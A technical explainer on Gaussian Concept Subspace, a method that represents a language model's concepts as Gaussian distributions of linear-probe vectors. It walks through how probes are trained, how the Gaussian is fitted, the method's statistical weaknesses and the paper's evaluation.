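# Gaussian Concept Subspace: representing a language model's concepts as distributions of vectors

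## Concept vectors and the problem of relying on one

Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) is a method for describing how a large language model represents a concept, such as "island" or "joy", in its internal numbers. The usual practice is to train one simple classifier for the concept and treat its weights as the concept's direction. GCS instead trains many classifiers on different samples of text, fits a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to the resulting directions, and draws new directions from it. This distribution, with its centre and spread, represents the concept in place of a single direction. Haiyan Zhao and five co-authors introduced the method in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, which they posted in September 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

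### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta and one of three that Zhao and colleagues study, the list has 4,096 entries, so each hidden state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Models of this type work from left to right, so a token's state can carry information only from that token and earlier ones. Only the last token's state can draw on the whole text, so researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, often use it to represent the text. However, the model uses that state to predict the next token, and it isn't guaranteed to be a fair summary of the whole text.

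Researchers compare two directions in such a space using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes neither cosine, because dividing by the lengths removes their effect. Two directions drawn uniformly at random in 4,096 dimensions will have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95 per cent of the time (calculated for this reference using the standard deviation, 1/√4096, or 0.016). A cosine of 0.3 is thus far larger than expected by chance, even though the angle is still 73 degrees.

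The classifier in GCS is a linear probe, here a logistic regression. It assigns each hidden state h a probability of coming from a text about the concept:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and the S-shaped function applied to the dot product w·h is the sigmoid. (Many implementations add a constant to w·h.) Training looks for the w that minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y w·h)) over the training texts, where y is 1 for texts about the concept and −1 for the others, plus an L2 penalty, which is a multiple of the squared length of w. With fewer texts than dimensions, some w will almost always separate the texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, and without a penalty the loss would keep falling as w grew longer. The penalty selects one finite w among the many that classify the training texts equally well.

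We can read w as a concept vector because the probability depends on h only through w·h. A small step along w raises the probability more than a step of the same size in any other direction, and a step perpendicular to w leaves it unchanged. The length of w affects only how steeply the probability rises, so dividing w by its length keeps only its direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call this vector a concept activation vector and define it as the perpendicular to the boundary between examples with the concept and examples without it.

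The difference-in-means vector is simpler to compute and needs no classifier. It is the average hidden state of the positive texts minus the average hidden state of the negative ones, and it can point in a quite different direction from a probe's weights. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the concept shifts a hidden state by (1, 0), while something unrelated, such as text length, pushes it back and forth along (1, 1). The unrelated pushes average out, so the difference in means is close to (1, 0). A probe separates the texts better with a direction near (1, −1), along which those pushes cancel. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives the general result that a probe's weights can diverge from the concept's own direction to suppress such distractors, and adds that the weights are sensitive to the penalty's strength and to the random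 seed when data are scarce.

The distinction matters because people use concept vectors for steering as well as classification. Steering means adding a concept vector to a model's hidden states while it generates text, to push the output towards the concept. For instance, a "joy" vector may turn an angry film review into a cheerful one. Two vectors can have similar effects even if they point in different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on three models, difference-in-means vectors and vectors found by optimisation had cosine similarities of at most 0.04 in absolute value but produced comparable changes in behaviour.

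### Why two probes for one concept disagree

Training a second probe for the same concept, even with the same method, produces a somewhat different vector. Part of the difference comes from which examples were drawn from a larger pool for the training set. The rest comes from how the pool was built: what counts as an example of the concept, what it is contrasted with and how the texts are worded. Using more data from the same pool reduces the variation due to sampling but not the variation due to how the pool was built.

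Sampling variation is the milder problem, at least for difference-in-means vectors. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured it on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples, then recomputed it from random subsets, 25 times at each size. At 100 pairs, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 for most datasets, and at 150 pairs it exceeded 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the method's stability, since each subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Probes seem to vary more. Zhao and colleagues found cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between probes trained on different subsets of one pool, but the comparison is loose because they used different texts and concepts.

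Changing the pool of examples can change a concept vector far more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built two vectors for each of 32 concepts in the same trained scene classifier, one from each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. All 32 concepts were common enough in both collections. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was 0.078 (0.087 in the paper's table), an angle of more than 85 degrees. For "ceiling" it was 0.267, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. The vectors still worked well as classifiers, averaging 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5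 per cent of ADE20k images.

The same thing happens in language models, and one experiment comes close to isolating the cause. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) kept the model, layer, recipe and underlying examples fixed, and varied only whether the prompts included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors built from different draws under one prompt type had cosines above 0.99. Between prompt types, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Filling in the answer also changes the token at which the hidden state is read, so some of this gap is expected, but cosines still ranged from 0.25 to 0.86 among the prompt types that all fill it in. Vectors from the seven prompt types steered about equally well on average, which is another reason not to treat a low cosine as proof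 that a vector is wrong.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes to predict whether an answer from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, was correct. They trained a separate probe on each of seven sets of questions, from trivia to school arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. The probes for two trivia-like sets had a cosine above 0.7, and each also worked on the other's questions. "Correct" may simply be a different concept in arithmetic than in trivia, in which case the low cosines are not a failure of the probes. But someone who trains a single probe on a single set has no way of noticing that the directions differ.

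The low cosines may matter less than they seem to. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that hidden states vary along relatively few directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in their data, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still classify everything the same way. They replace the dot product w₁·w₂ with w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance of the test data, and rescale to match, which gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. The adjusted measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, so their figure of 0.078 probably overstates the disagreement, though the explanations they built by two other methods also changed with the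 collection.

The pool of training examples also includes negative ones, and the choice of these affects the vector. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained vectors for medical features of skin lesions. Accuracy was 50 to 65 per cent when the negative examples were random images and 60 to 75 per cent when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The meaning of the vector could also change substantially. The choice of negative examples is a risk for GCS too. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write "positive samples" and "negative samples" for each concept, and they print one randomly picked text of each kind for each of their four sports concepts. All four positive texts are upbeat, with eager fans and electric atmospheres, while all four negative texts describe something going wrong, such as a marathon short of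 water or a badminton tournament full of controversy. Eight texts are too few to prove much, but if the pattern holds across the pool, a probe for "cycling competition" could partly be detecting good news, and every probe trained on any subset of that pool would share the fault.

### Repeated probes before GCS

The idea of training the probe many times dates back to the introduction of concept activation vectors. Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images will yield a vector, so they built a check into their technique, TCAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of images of one class, such as zebras, for which a small step along a concept's vector, such as "striped", raises the model's score for that class. A fraction of 0.5 suggests no consistent influence. Kim and colleagues trained each vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, using a new batch of random counterexamples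 each time, and ran a two-sided t-test of the resulting TCAV scores against 0.5. The test removed some spurious results, including high scores for "dotted" in zebras.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, state that the final score in this procedure is the average over the runs. They explain that one run is not enough because a practitioner may get 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the next, and draw opposite conclusions. They also prove that the variance of the vectors themselves falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random examples.

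Redrawing does not settle which layer to look at, however. Nicolson and colleagues found a network in which the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although probes at every layer recognised shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy. Such outright contradictions were uncommon. On a scale from 0 (layers evenly split on the direction of influence) to 1 (all agree), the average was 0.841 for their synthetic images and 0.868 for a standard photograph classifier, but 23 and 14 per cent of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or lower. They speculate that different layers represent different components of a concept. GCS avoids the question by fitting a separate Gaussian at each layer.

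TCAV already computes many vectors for each concept, but uses them only to calculate an average score and run a t-test. Zhao and colleagues keep the vectors and model their distribution. They also redraw the positive texts along with the negative ones, whereas TCAV holds the concept examples fixed.

There are two motives for representing a concept as a distribution of vectors instead of a single vector. The first is that a single vector varies with the data and the training, which makes it an unreliable basis for anything built on it. The second is that a concept has many facets, and one direction cannot represent them all. These claims sound alike, and a distribution seems to address both, but they are distinct and have different consequences.

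If instability is the problem, each probe is a noisy estimate of a single direction. The scatter should shrink as the training sets grow, the centre of the cloud should be the best estimate, and vectors far from it should be worse estimates. If facets are the problem, some scatter should remain however much data is used. A vector far from the centre should then represent a particular facet, such as "island" as a holiday destination rather than as a fishing community, and averaging would blur these facets together.

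Random subsets of one pool are much better suited to testing the instability claim than to finding facets. A subset of a thousand texts will contain nearly the same mix of holiday islands and fishing islands as the whole pool, so every probe estimates the same blend. Finding facets would require sorting the texts first and training a probe on each group. Ying and colleagues did roughly that for truth, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), extracted directions that worked across all domains, removed those from the hidden states, and trained new probes on one domain at a time. The new probes still worked on their own domain but fell towards chance on the others. Steering along these narrow directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering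 along the general one made performance slightly worse. The facets therefore look real for truth, but Ying and colleagues found them by deliberately varying the domain. It is still unknown whether a Gaussian fitted to random subsets of a mixed pool would contain any of them.

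## How to fit the Gaussian, step by step

Fitting a GCS for one concept at one layer takes six steps. The numbers are the settings that Zhao and colleagues used.

1. Build the pool: have GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 texts that are not about it.
2. Run every text through the language model and save the hidden state of its last token at the chosen layer.
3. Draw 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts at random, train a logistic regression on their hidden states with penalty weight λ = 1.0, and divide its weights by their length. This gives one observed vector.
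4. Put the texts back and repeat step 3 until there are 1,000 observed vectors.
5. For each coordinate j, compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the 1,000 values. Together, the means form the mean vector.
6. Draw sampled vectors, with coordinates vⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼzⱼ, where each zⱼ is a random number from the standard bell curve. Keep only vectors "within 1σ" of the mean vector.

Zhao and colleagues write that they sample "with replacement", which seems to mean that a text can appear in more than one training set but not twice in the same one. They test each observed vector on 8,000 other texts, which fits training sets of 2,000 different texts.

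### What the steps cost

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for no more than 100 texts at a time so that it would keep following instructions. At the batch sizes in their printed prompts, generating the 160,000 texts for 16 concepts would take about 2,600 requests. Reading the hidden states takes less work, because one pass through the model gives the states at every layer. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the hidden states for each concept take up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

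Each layer has its own space of hidden states, so it needs its own 1,000 probes. Zhao and colleagues do most of their evaluation at the penultimate layer, but they steer at every layer except the first and last. In Llama-2-7B, that means training 30,000 probes across 30 layers for a single concept. Because each layer's Gaussian is fitted separately, a vector sampled at layer 10 has no connection to one sampled at layer 11, even though the same subset of texts could have produced a matching pair of probes.

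Estimating the mean vector takes far fewer than 1,000 probes. If observed vectors have an average cosine of 0.85 with one another, the average of 20 should have a cosine of about 0.996 with the average of infinitely many. This figure was calculated for this reference, treating each observed vector as a fixed direction plus independent noise. Using 1,000 probes mainly improves the estimate of the spread. A hundred probes give each coordinate's standard deviation to within about 7 per cent, and a thousand to within about 2 per cent.

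The penalty weight λ is easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues' formula averages the loss over the training texts, but scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sums the loss and multiplies it by a setting called C. With 2,000 texts, the default of C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.0005, a penalty 2,000 times weaker than λ = 1.0.

This can change the vector's direction as well as its length. At the best solution, the weights satisfy

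λw = (1/n) Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

where n is the number of training texts, hᵢ is the hidden state of text i, tᵢ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the probe's predicted probability. A very heavy penalty keeps w so short that every pᵢ stays close to one half. The right-hand side is then a quarter of the difference between the average positive and average negative hidden state, so the probe points along the difference-in-means vector. A light penalty lets it turn away from that vector to separate the texts better. Whether 1.0 is heavy or light depends on the size of the hidden states, which varies between layers and models.

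### The diagonal covariance

A full Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million separate entries, which describe how each pair of coordinates varies together. A thousand observed vectors are too few to determine them. Their deviations from the mean vector span at most 999 dimensions, so the estimated variance would be zero in the other 3,097. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the coordinates vary independently, which makes the matrix diagonal and leaves only 4,096 variances to estimate.

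The diagonal Gaussian ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose that, in two dimensions, half the probes deviate from the mean vector by (0.1, 0.1) and the other half by (−0.1, −0.1). Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted Gaussian will produce deviations like (0.1, −0.1), which no probe has, as often as deviations like (0.1, 0.1).

In 4,096 dimensions the loss can be much larger. By the formula for λw, a probe's weights are a weighted sum of its training texts' hidden states, so if those states vary along few directions, the probes do too. If the probes varied along only 100 directions, a diagonal Gaussian with similar variance in every coordinate would put about 2 per cent of its scatter along those directions and the rest where the probes hardly varied (calculated for this reference).

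This misplaced scatter may do little harm to classification, as Ying and colleagues' results with a covariance-weighted cosine suggested for truth probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models, layers and kinds of concept. The scatter matters more for steering, because adding a sampled vector pushes the hidden state along all of the vector's components, including those where real texts never vary.

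The diagonal covariance also makes it harder to capture a concept's facets. A shift from holiday islands to fishing islands would change many coordinates together, and the fitted Gaussian would not preserve that pattern even if the observed vectors contained it. Other methods can keep some of the correlations, such as fitting a few shared directions plus independent noise, or sampling random combinations of the observed deviations.

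### A cloud around one point

Despite its name, Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) describes a cloud of vectors around a mean, not a linear subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a subspace in the standard way, as the set of all vectors that one can build by adding and scaling a few basis vectors. Such a set contains zero, and for every vector v it also contains −v. The GCS cloud is far from zero and from the opposite direction. It also isn't confined to a smaller set of dimensions, because every coordinate has some variance, so 4,096 sampled vectors would almost certainly span the entire space.

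This limits what researchers can do with the result. With a linear subspace, they can remove a concept by deleting the part of each hidden state that lies inside the subspace, then check whether a classifier can still find the concept in what remains. Naowarat and colleagues did this for gender and profession in BERT, an older Google language model. The subspace from logistic regression contained all the information about the concept that a classifier could use, but a new classifier could still recover much of it from outside the subspace. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, found a different subspace that contained just as much and left almost nothing outside. So different estimation methods can find different good subspaces for the same concept. GCS uses logistic regression all 1,000 times, so its spread doesn't include the variation between estimation methods.

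### What "within 1σ" could mean

"Within one standard deviation" is clear in one dimension, where it covers about 68 per cent of draws from a Gaussian, but not in 4,096 dimensions. The natural way to measure distance is to divide each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, then take the length of the resulting vector. For a Gaussian draw, that length is almost always between 62 and 66, because thousands of small deviations add up. The chance of a length below 1 is less than one in 10 to the power of 6,500, so drawing vectors and discarding those that are too far away would in practice leave none.

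The rule must therefore do something else, but Zhao and colleagues don't define it. It might limit each coordinate separately, redrawing any zⱼ outside the range from −1 to 1. It might draw each coordinate uniformly from that range. Or it might shrink the whole deviation until its length is 1. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the average cosine between two sampled vectors under each rule, assuming observed vectors have an average cosine of 0.85.

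| Label | Gaussian draw, cut off at n in each coordinate | Even draw from −n to n in each coordinate | Whole deviation shrunk to length n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2σ | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3σ | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 4σ | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 5σ | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Zhao and colleagues report cosines above 0.93 between vectors sampled within 1σ, and of 0.88 to 0.93 between sampled and observed vectors. Both coordinate-by-coordinate rules fit, since they predict about 0.90 between sampled and observed vectors. Ordinary Gaussian draws with no limit would give 0.85 for both comparisons, which is too low. Zhao and colleagues are unlikely to have shrunk the whole deviation, because all five labels would then produce practically the same vectors, yet they found that accuracy tended to fall as they sampled further from the centre.

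The cut-off reading is closest to the paper's wording, which says the vectors are sampled from the Gaussian "in 1σ". Under that reading, 3σ, 4σ and 5σ give nearly the same distribution, because few values drawn from a bell curve fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the vectors are instead drawn evenly across the range, those at 5σ are far more scattered than any real probe. The published cosines at 1σ don't show which of these two readings is right, so anyone repeating the work should take the rule from the code that Zhao and colleagues released, or state which one they chose.

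### What the spread measures

Because of the L2 penalty, training a probe twice on the same texts gives the same vector, apart from tiny numerical errors. The scatter among observed vectors therefore comes almost entirely from which texts each probe was trained on.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied this kind of scatter by holding the positive examples fixed and drawing N random counterexamples. They prove that for large N, the vector's deviations from its limit are approximately Gaussian, with a variance proportional to 1/N. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vector converges to a limit and that the counterexamples surround the average positive example. This gives GCS some justification for using a Gaussian, though the theorem has a full covariance matrix. But a good Gaussian fit would not be evidence of facets, since sampling noise alone produces that shape.

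Their experiments, with N between 10 and 300, broadly agree, though less closely for probes than for difference-in-means vectors. At one layer of a sentiment classifier based on BERT, their fitted curve for the variance of logistic regression vectors was 4.02/N + 0.121. At N = 300, the constant is about nine times the 4.02/N term. For difference-in-means vectors at the same layer, the constant was practically zero.

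GCS redraws the positive texts too, so the theorem doesn't cover it exactly. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) let both the positive and negative examples vary and find the same 1/N decay. If the aim is a stable vector, both papers advise against splitting up the data. For steering, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a difference-in-means vector computed from as many examples as the budget allows. They recommend many small runs only for TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues recommend estimating one vector and its covariance from all the examples. For difference-in-means, the variance of each coordinate can be computed without retraining. It is the coordinate's variance among the positive texts divided by the number of those texts, plus the same quantity for the negative texts.

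Training each probe on more texts should tighten the GCS cloud. If the average cosine between observed vectors is 0.85, the middle of the range that Zhao and colleagues report, the shared direction accounts for 0.85 of each unit vector's squared length and noise for 0.15. Five times as many texts per probe should cut the noise to 0.03 and raise the cosine to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.03), or about 0.97 (calculated for this reference). This assumes that the variance of probes falls as 1/N, where N is the number of texts per probe. If it falls more slowly, the cosine would rise less. The extra texts would have to be new, because one such probe would use the whole existing pool of 5,000 texts of each kind. Any two of the current training sets also share about a fifth of their texts, which makes the probes more alike than they would be on fresh data. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.96.

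An easier test reuses the existing texts. Halving the training sets to 500 texts of each kind should lower the average cosine from 0.85 to a little over 0.7. Zhao and colleagues used only one size, so they can't show how their spread depends on training set size.

We can also estimate how much of the scatter could come from facets, using the earlier example of holiday and fishing islands. If each kind makes up half of the positive texts, a random draw of 1,000 will typically contain between 486 and 514 of each. If a probe blends the two directions in proportion to the texts, as a difference-in-means vector does, this variation would account for less than 1 per cent of the scatter, even if the two directions were perpendicular (calculated for this reference). The cloud would therefore consist almost entirely of noise even if the facets were real and important.

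Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the variation in a follow-up with the same lead author, *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They describe the irrelevant features that diverse data bring into a concept vector as noise, and try to filter them out with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many candidate features. They keep only the features that differ most between positive and negative texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of four filter settings steered better than an ordinary probe for four of six behaviours and worse for the other two. The gains were 2 to 8 percentage points on 50 prompts per behaviour, which could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that filtering helps probes.

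### Flaws that every probe shares

The pool may be badly built even if the spread is small. For 12 of the 16 concepts, Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o to include the concept's name in every positive text. The prompt for "island" ends with a request to "include 'island' in these texts". For the negative texts, they requested random paragraphs about populated places that have nothing to do with islands, so the word will rarely appear. A probe could separate the two sets almost perfectly by detecting the word "island", without responding to the idea of land surrounded by water.

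The positive prompts limit texts about places and films to 30 words and require 30 to 50 words for animals, while the negative prompts set no length. The positive prompts also list what to cover, such as an island's coastline, transport and main industries, so the texts read like compressed catalogue entries. Only the four sports concepts have equally plain positive and negative prompts. Their printed examples still differ in tone, and the animal examples do too, though less strongly. The positive texts describe a penguin, an anglerfish, a dragonfly and a Maine Coon cat in neutral terms, while all four negative texts mention a threat or hardship, such as poaching or habitat loss.

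Using other animals or places as negative examples stops a probe from succeeding just by recognising the general topic. But the other differences between positive and negative texts are in every training set, so with more texts per probe, the probes would converge on a flawed direction and their average cosine would approach 1. A better pool would match the positive and negative texts in length and style, and would separate the word from the concept. Some positive texts would describe an island without naming it, and some negative texts would mention the word in passing, as in a story about a city office with a picture of an island on the wall.

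## How to check that the vectors represent the concept

Zhao and colleagues checked whether sampled vectors point the same way as observed ones, whether they classify texts as accurately, and whether related concepts have similar vectors. They call the first two properties faithfulness and the third plausibility. They used 16 concepts in four groups: sports events (such as "tennis tournament"), populated places ("island"), animals ("bird") and film genres ("horror"). They tested the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and Google's Gemma-7B.

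These results are from 2024, on models that are now old, and nobody seems to have published a later test of GCS. The 2025 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues compares its denoised vectors with ordinary probes and difference-in-means vectors, but not with GCS. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for locating a concept in a model's hidden states, but GCS isn't among them. The most similar method it tests is a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the hidden states themselves and uses no probes.

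### Similarity

The similarity check compares the average cosine similarity among observed vectors, among sampled vectors, and between the two sets. Zhao and colleagues expect all three averages to be about equal if the sampled vectors are faithful. The match is imperfect by that standard. The average is roughly 0.8 to 0.9 among observed vectors, above 0.93 among sampled vectors, and 0.88 to 0.93 between the two sets. The pattern is much the same in all three models.

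The second and third figures can be calculated from the first. Observed vectors have length 1, so if their average cosine is 0.85, the mean vector has a squared length of 0.85 and the remaining 0.15 is the total variance across all coordinates. Keeping only the part of a bell curve within one standard deviation of the mean leaves 29 per cent of its variance, so a sampled vector has an average squared length of 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.894. Two sampled vectors share only the mean vector, so their dot product averages 0.85 and their cosine is 0.85/0.894, or 0.95. The cosine between a sampled and an observed vector is 0.85/√0.894, or 0.90.

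The table repeats the calculation, made for this reference, for other starting values. It assumes the cut-off reading of "within 1σ".

| Average cosine among observed vectors | Predicted among sampled vectors | Predicted between the sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The last row is roughly what a meaningless concept would produce. If someone labelled the pool's texts positive or negative at random and computed difference-in-means vectors from subsets of the usual size, any two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.2, because their subsets share about a fifth of their texts. Sampling within 1σ would more than double that cosine. So neither high agreement among sampled vectors nor their agreement with the observed vectors is evidence about the model.

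The cosines among observed vectors are 0.8 to 0.9, far above 0.2, so the probes are picking up a consistent difference between the positive and negative texts. We can't tell from the cosines whether that difference is the concept. The cosines tend to rise through the layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to mean that concepts become more refined. The rise could also reflect the size of the hidden states, which affects how strongly a fixed penalty acts on the probe.

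Even a genuine cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether they do the same job. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the texts' hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the first coordinate decides almost every classification and the probes mostly agree. The covariance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used on truth probes, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, allows for this. With Σ again as the covariance of the test data, it is:

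cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

For the two probes above, this gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) tests how well the Mahalanobis cosine and the ordinary cosine predict transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. It covers three models and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. In every setting, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in transfer, while a fit on the ordinary cosine accounted for between 6 and 72 per cent. The paper explains the near-linear relationship using the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the gap between its average scores for the two classes divided by the spread of scores within each class. Transfer performance and the Mahalanobis cosine are both S-shaped functions of this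 ratio, and their curvature largely cancels when one is plotted against the other.

The relationship is weaker for difference-in-means vectors, where it accounts for 79 per cent. This could matter for GCS, because a heavy penalty pushes probes towards the difference in means. The measure also needs labelled texts from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can test the probe on them directly. Here it would mainly be useful for showing whether two vectors that look different are practically the same classifier.

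### Accuracy

Zhao and colleagues test each observed vector on the 8,000 texts not used to train its probe, and each sampled vector on all 10,000. Sampled vectors are usually at least as accurate as observed ones, most clearly within 1σ and 2σ. Accuracy tends to fall with distance from the centre, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that central vectors may represent the concept better.

Averaging would produce this pattern for any set of noisy probes. Each observed vector is a shared direction plus noise from its particular 2,000 texts, and averaging 1,000 such vectors removes almost all of that noise. Sampling within 1σ restores only 29 per cent of the variance, within 2σ 77 per cent, and within 3σ 97 per cent (calculated for this reference). At 3σ, a sampled vector is about as noisy as an observed one. The diagonal covariance probably contributes to the pattern too, because it places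 much of the noise along directions in which real texts hardly vary.

A single probe trained on the whole pool also reduces noise, because it is trained on five times as many texts as each observed vector. Zhao and colleagues leave this probe out of the accuracy comparison, so the result doesn't show that a distribution classifies better than one well-trained probe. The result also provides little evidence about whether the vectors represent different facets of the concept. A vector that represented only holiday islands would have lower overall accuracy because it would do badly on texts about fishing islands, even if it captured its own facet perfectly. Finding such vectors would require scoring each kind of island text separately.

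The two sets of vectors are also tested differently. Zhao and colleagues test the sampled vectors on all 10,000 texts because these vectors "are not trained on the dataset". But each text appears in about 200 of the 1,000 training sets, so the mean vector depends on every text in the test, which can inflate accuracy a good deal. If the labels were random, no vector could beat 50 per cent on new texts. The difference-in-means vector computed from all 10,000 texts would still classify about 74 per cent of those same texts correctly if hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, and about 54 per cent if they varied in only 100 (calculated for this reference). The bias is probably smaller for concepts as easy to separate as these, but the published comparison doesn't rule it out.

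The remedy is to set some texts aside before drawing any training sets. Naowarat and colleagues go further and divide their data into three separate parts, for finding a concept's subspace, training the classifiers that check it, and running the final test. This made a difference with the erasure method LEACE. It guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from outside the subspace in the data used to fit it, but in unseen data from HuBERT, a speech model, some of the information remained outside the subspace.

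Even a fair accuracy test can't establish that a vector matches its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then trained a second probe to distinguish 50 of the first probe's false positives from ordinary images without the concept. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any horse labelled as one. On average, the second probes still classified the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine between a concept's two probes was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

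Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as pasture around horses. Some of the overlap may instead come from features of the concept itself, since an image mistaken for a horse could show a cow, which also has four legs, hooves and a short coat. Their second experiment tested the effect of surroundings directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the fall.

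These probes had far less training data than those in GCS and used no penalty, so the percentages won't apply to language models. The problem could easily still occur there, because the GPT-4o prompts put the word "island" in every positive island text. Averaging a thousand probes that detect the word would only produce a better detector of the word. A quick first check is to read the negative texts that score highest. If they mention islands in passing, or just sound like catalogue entries, the vector is probably responding to something other than the concept.

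These tests also require a threshold. The probe formula in Zhao and colleagues has no constant, so it classifies a text as positive when the dot product is above zero. A vector from a probe with a constant, or from a difference in means, needs its own threshold. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got the best accuracy by setting it halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative examples.

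### Plausibility

To check plausibility, Zhao and colleagues draw 1,000 vectors per concept within 1σ and average the cosines over all pairs of vectors from two concepts. (The printed formula divides by half the number of pairs, which would double the result and is presumably a misprint.) They show the averages in a 16-by-16 heatmap. Concepts in the same group are generally more similar to each other than to the rest, and the sports events are especially close. In the two Llama models, places and animals are also relatively close. "Island" is nearer to "bird" and "fish" than to "insect" and "cat", which Zhao and colleagues say fits human intuition.

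The paper also plots each concept as one point, the average of its sampled vectors, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most. Plotting the points along these two directions gives a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of their variation as possible. The groups of concepts form clusters, most clearly for sports and films.

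The spread of the Gaussian has almost no effect on the PCA plots or the heatmaps. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues redraw the PCA plots with the fitted mean vectors and get nearly identical results. This is expected, since averaging 1,000 samples from a symmetrical distribution gives roughly its centre. The heatmaps are almost as predictable. If each concept's observed vectors have an average cosine of 0.85 with each other, each heatmap entry should be about 0.95 times the cosine between the two concepts' mean vectors (calculated for this reference). Even one observed vector per concept should give the same pattern, with the cosines scaled by about 0.85 and some random error. Zhao and colleagues don't compare these results with single probes, so the plausibility results don't support using a distribution.

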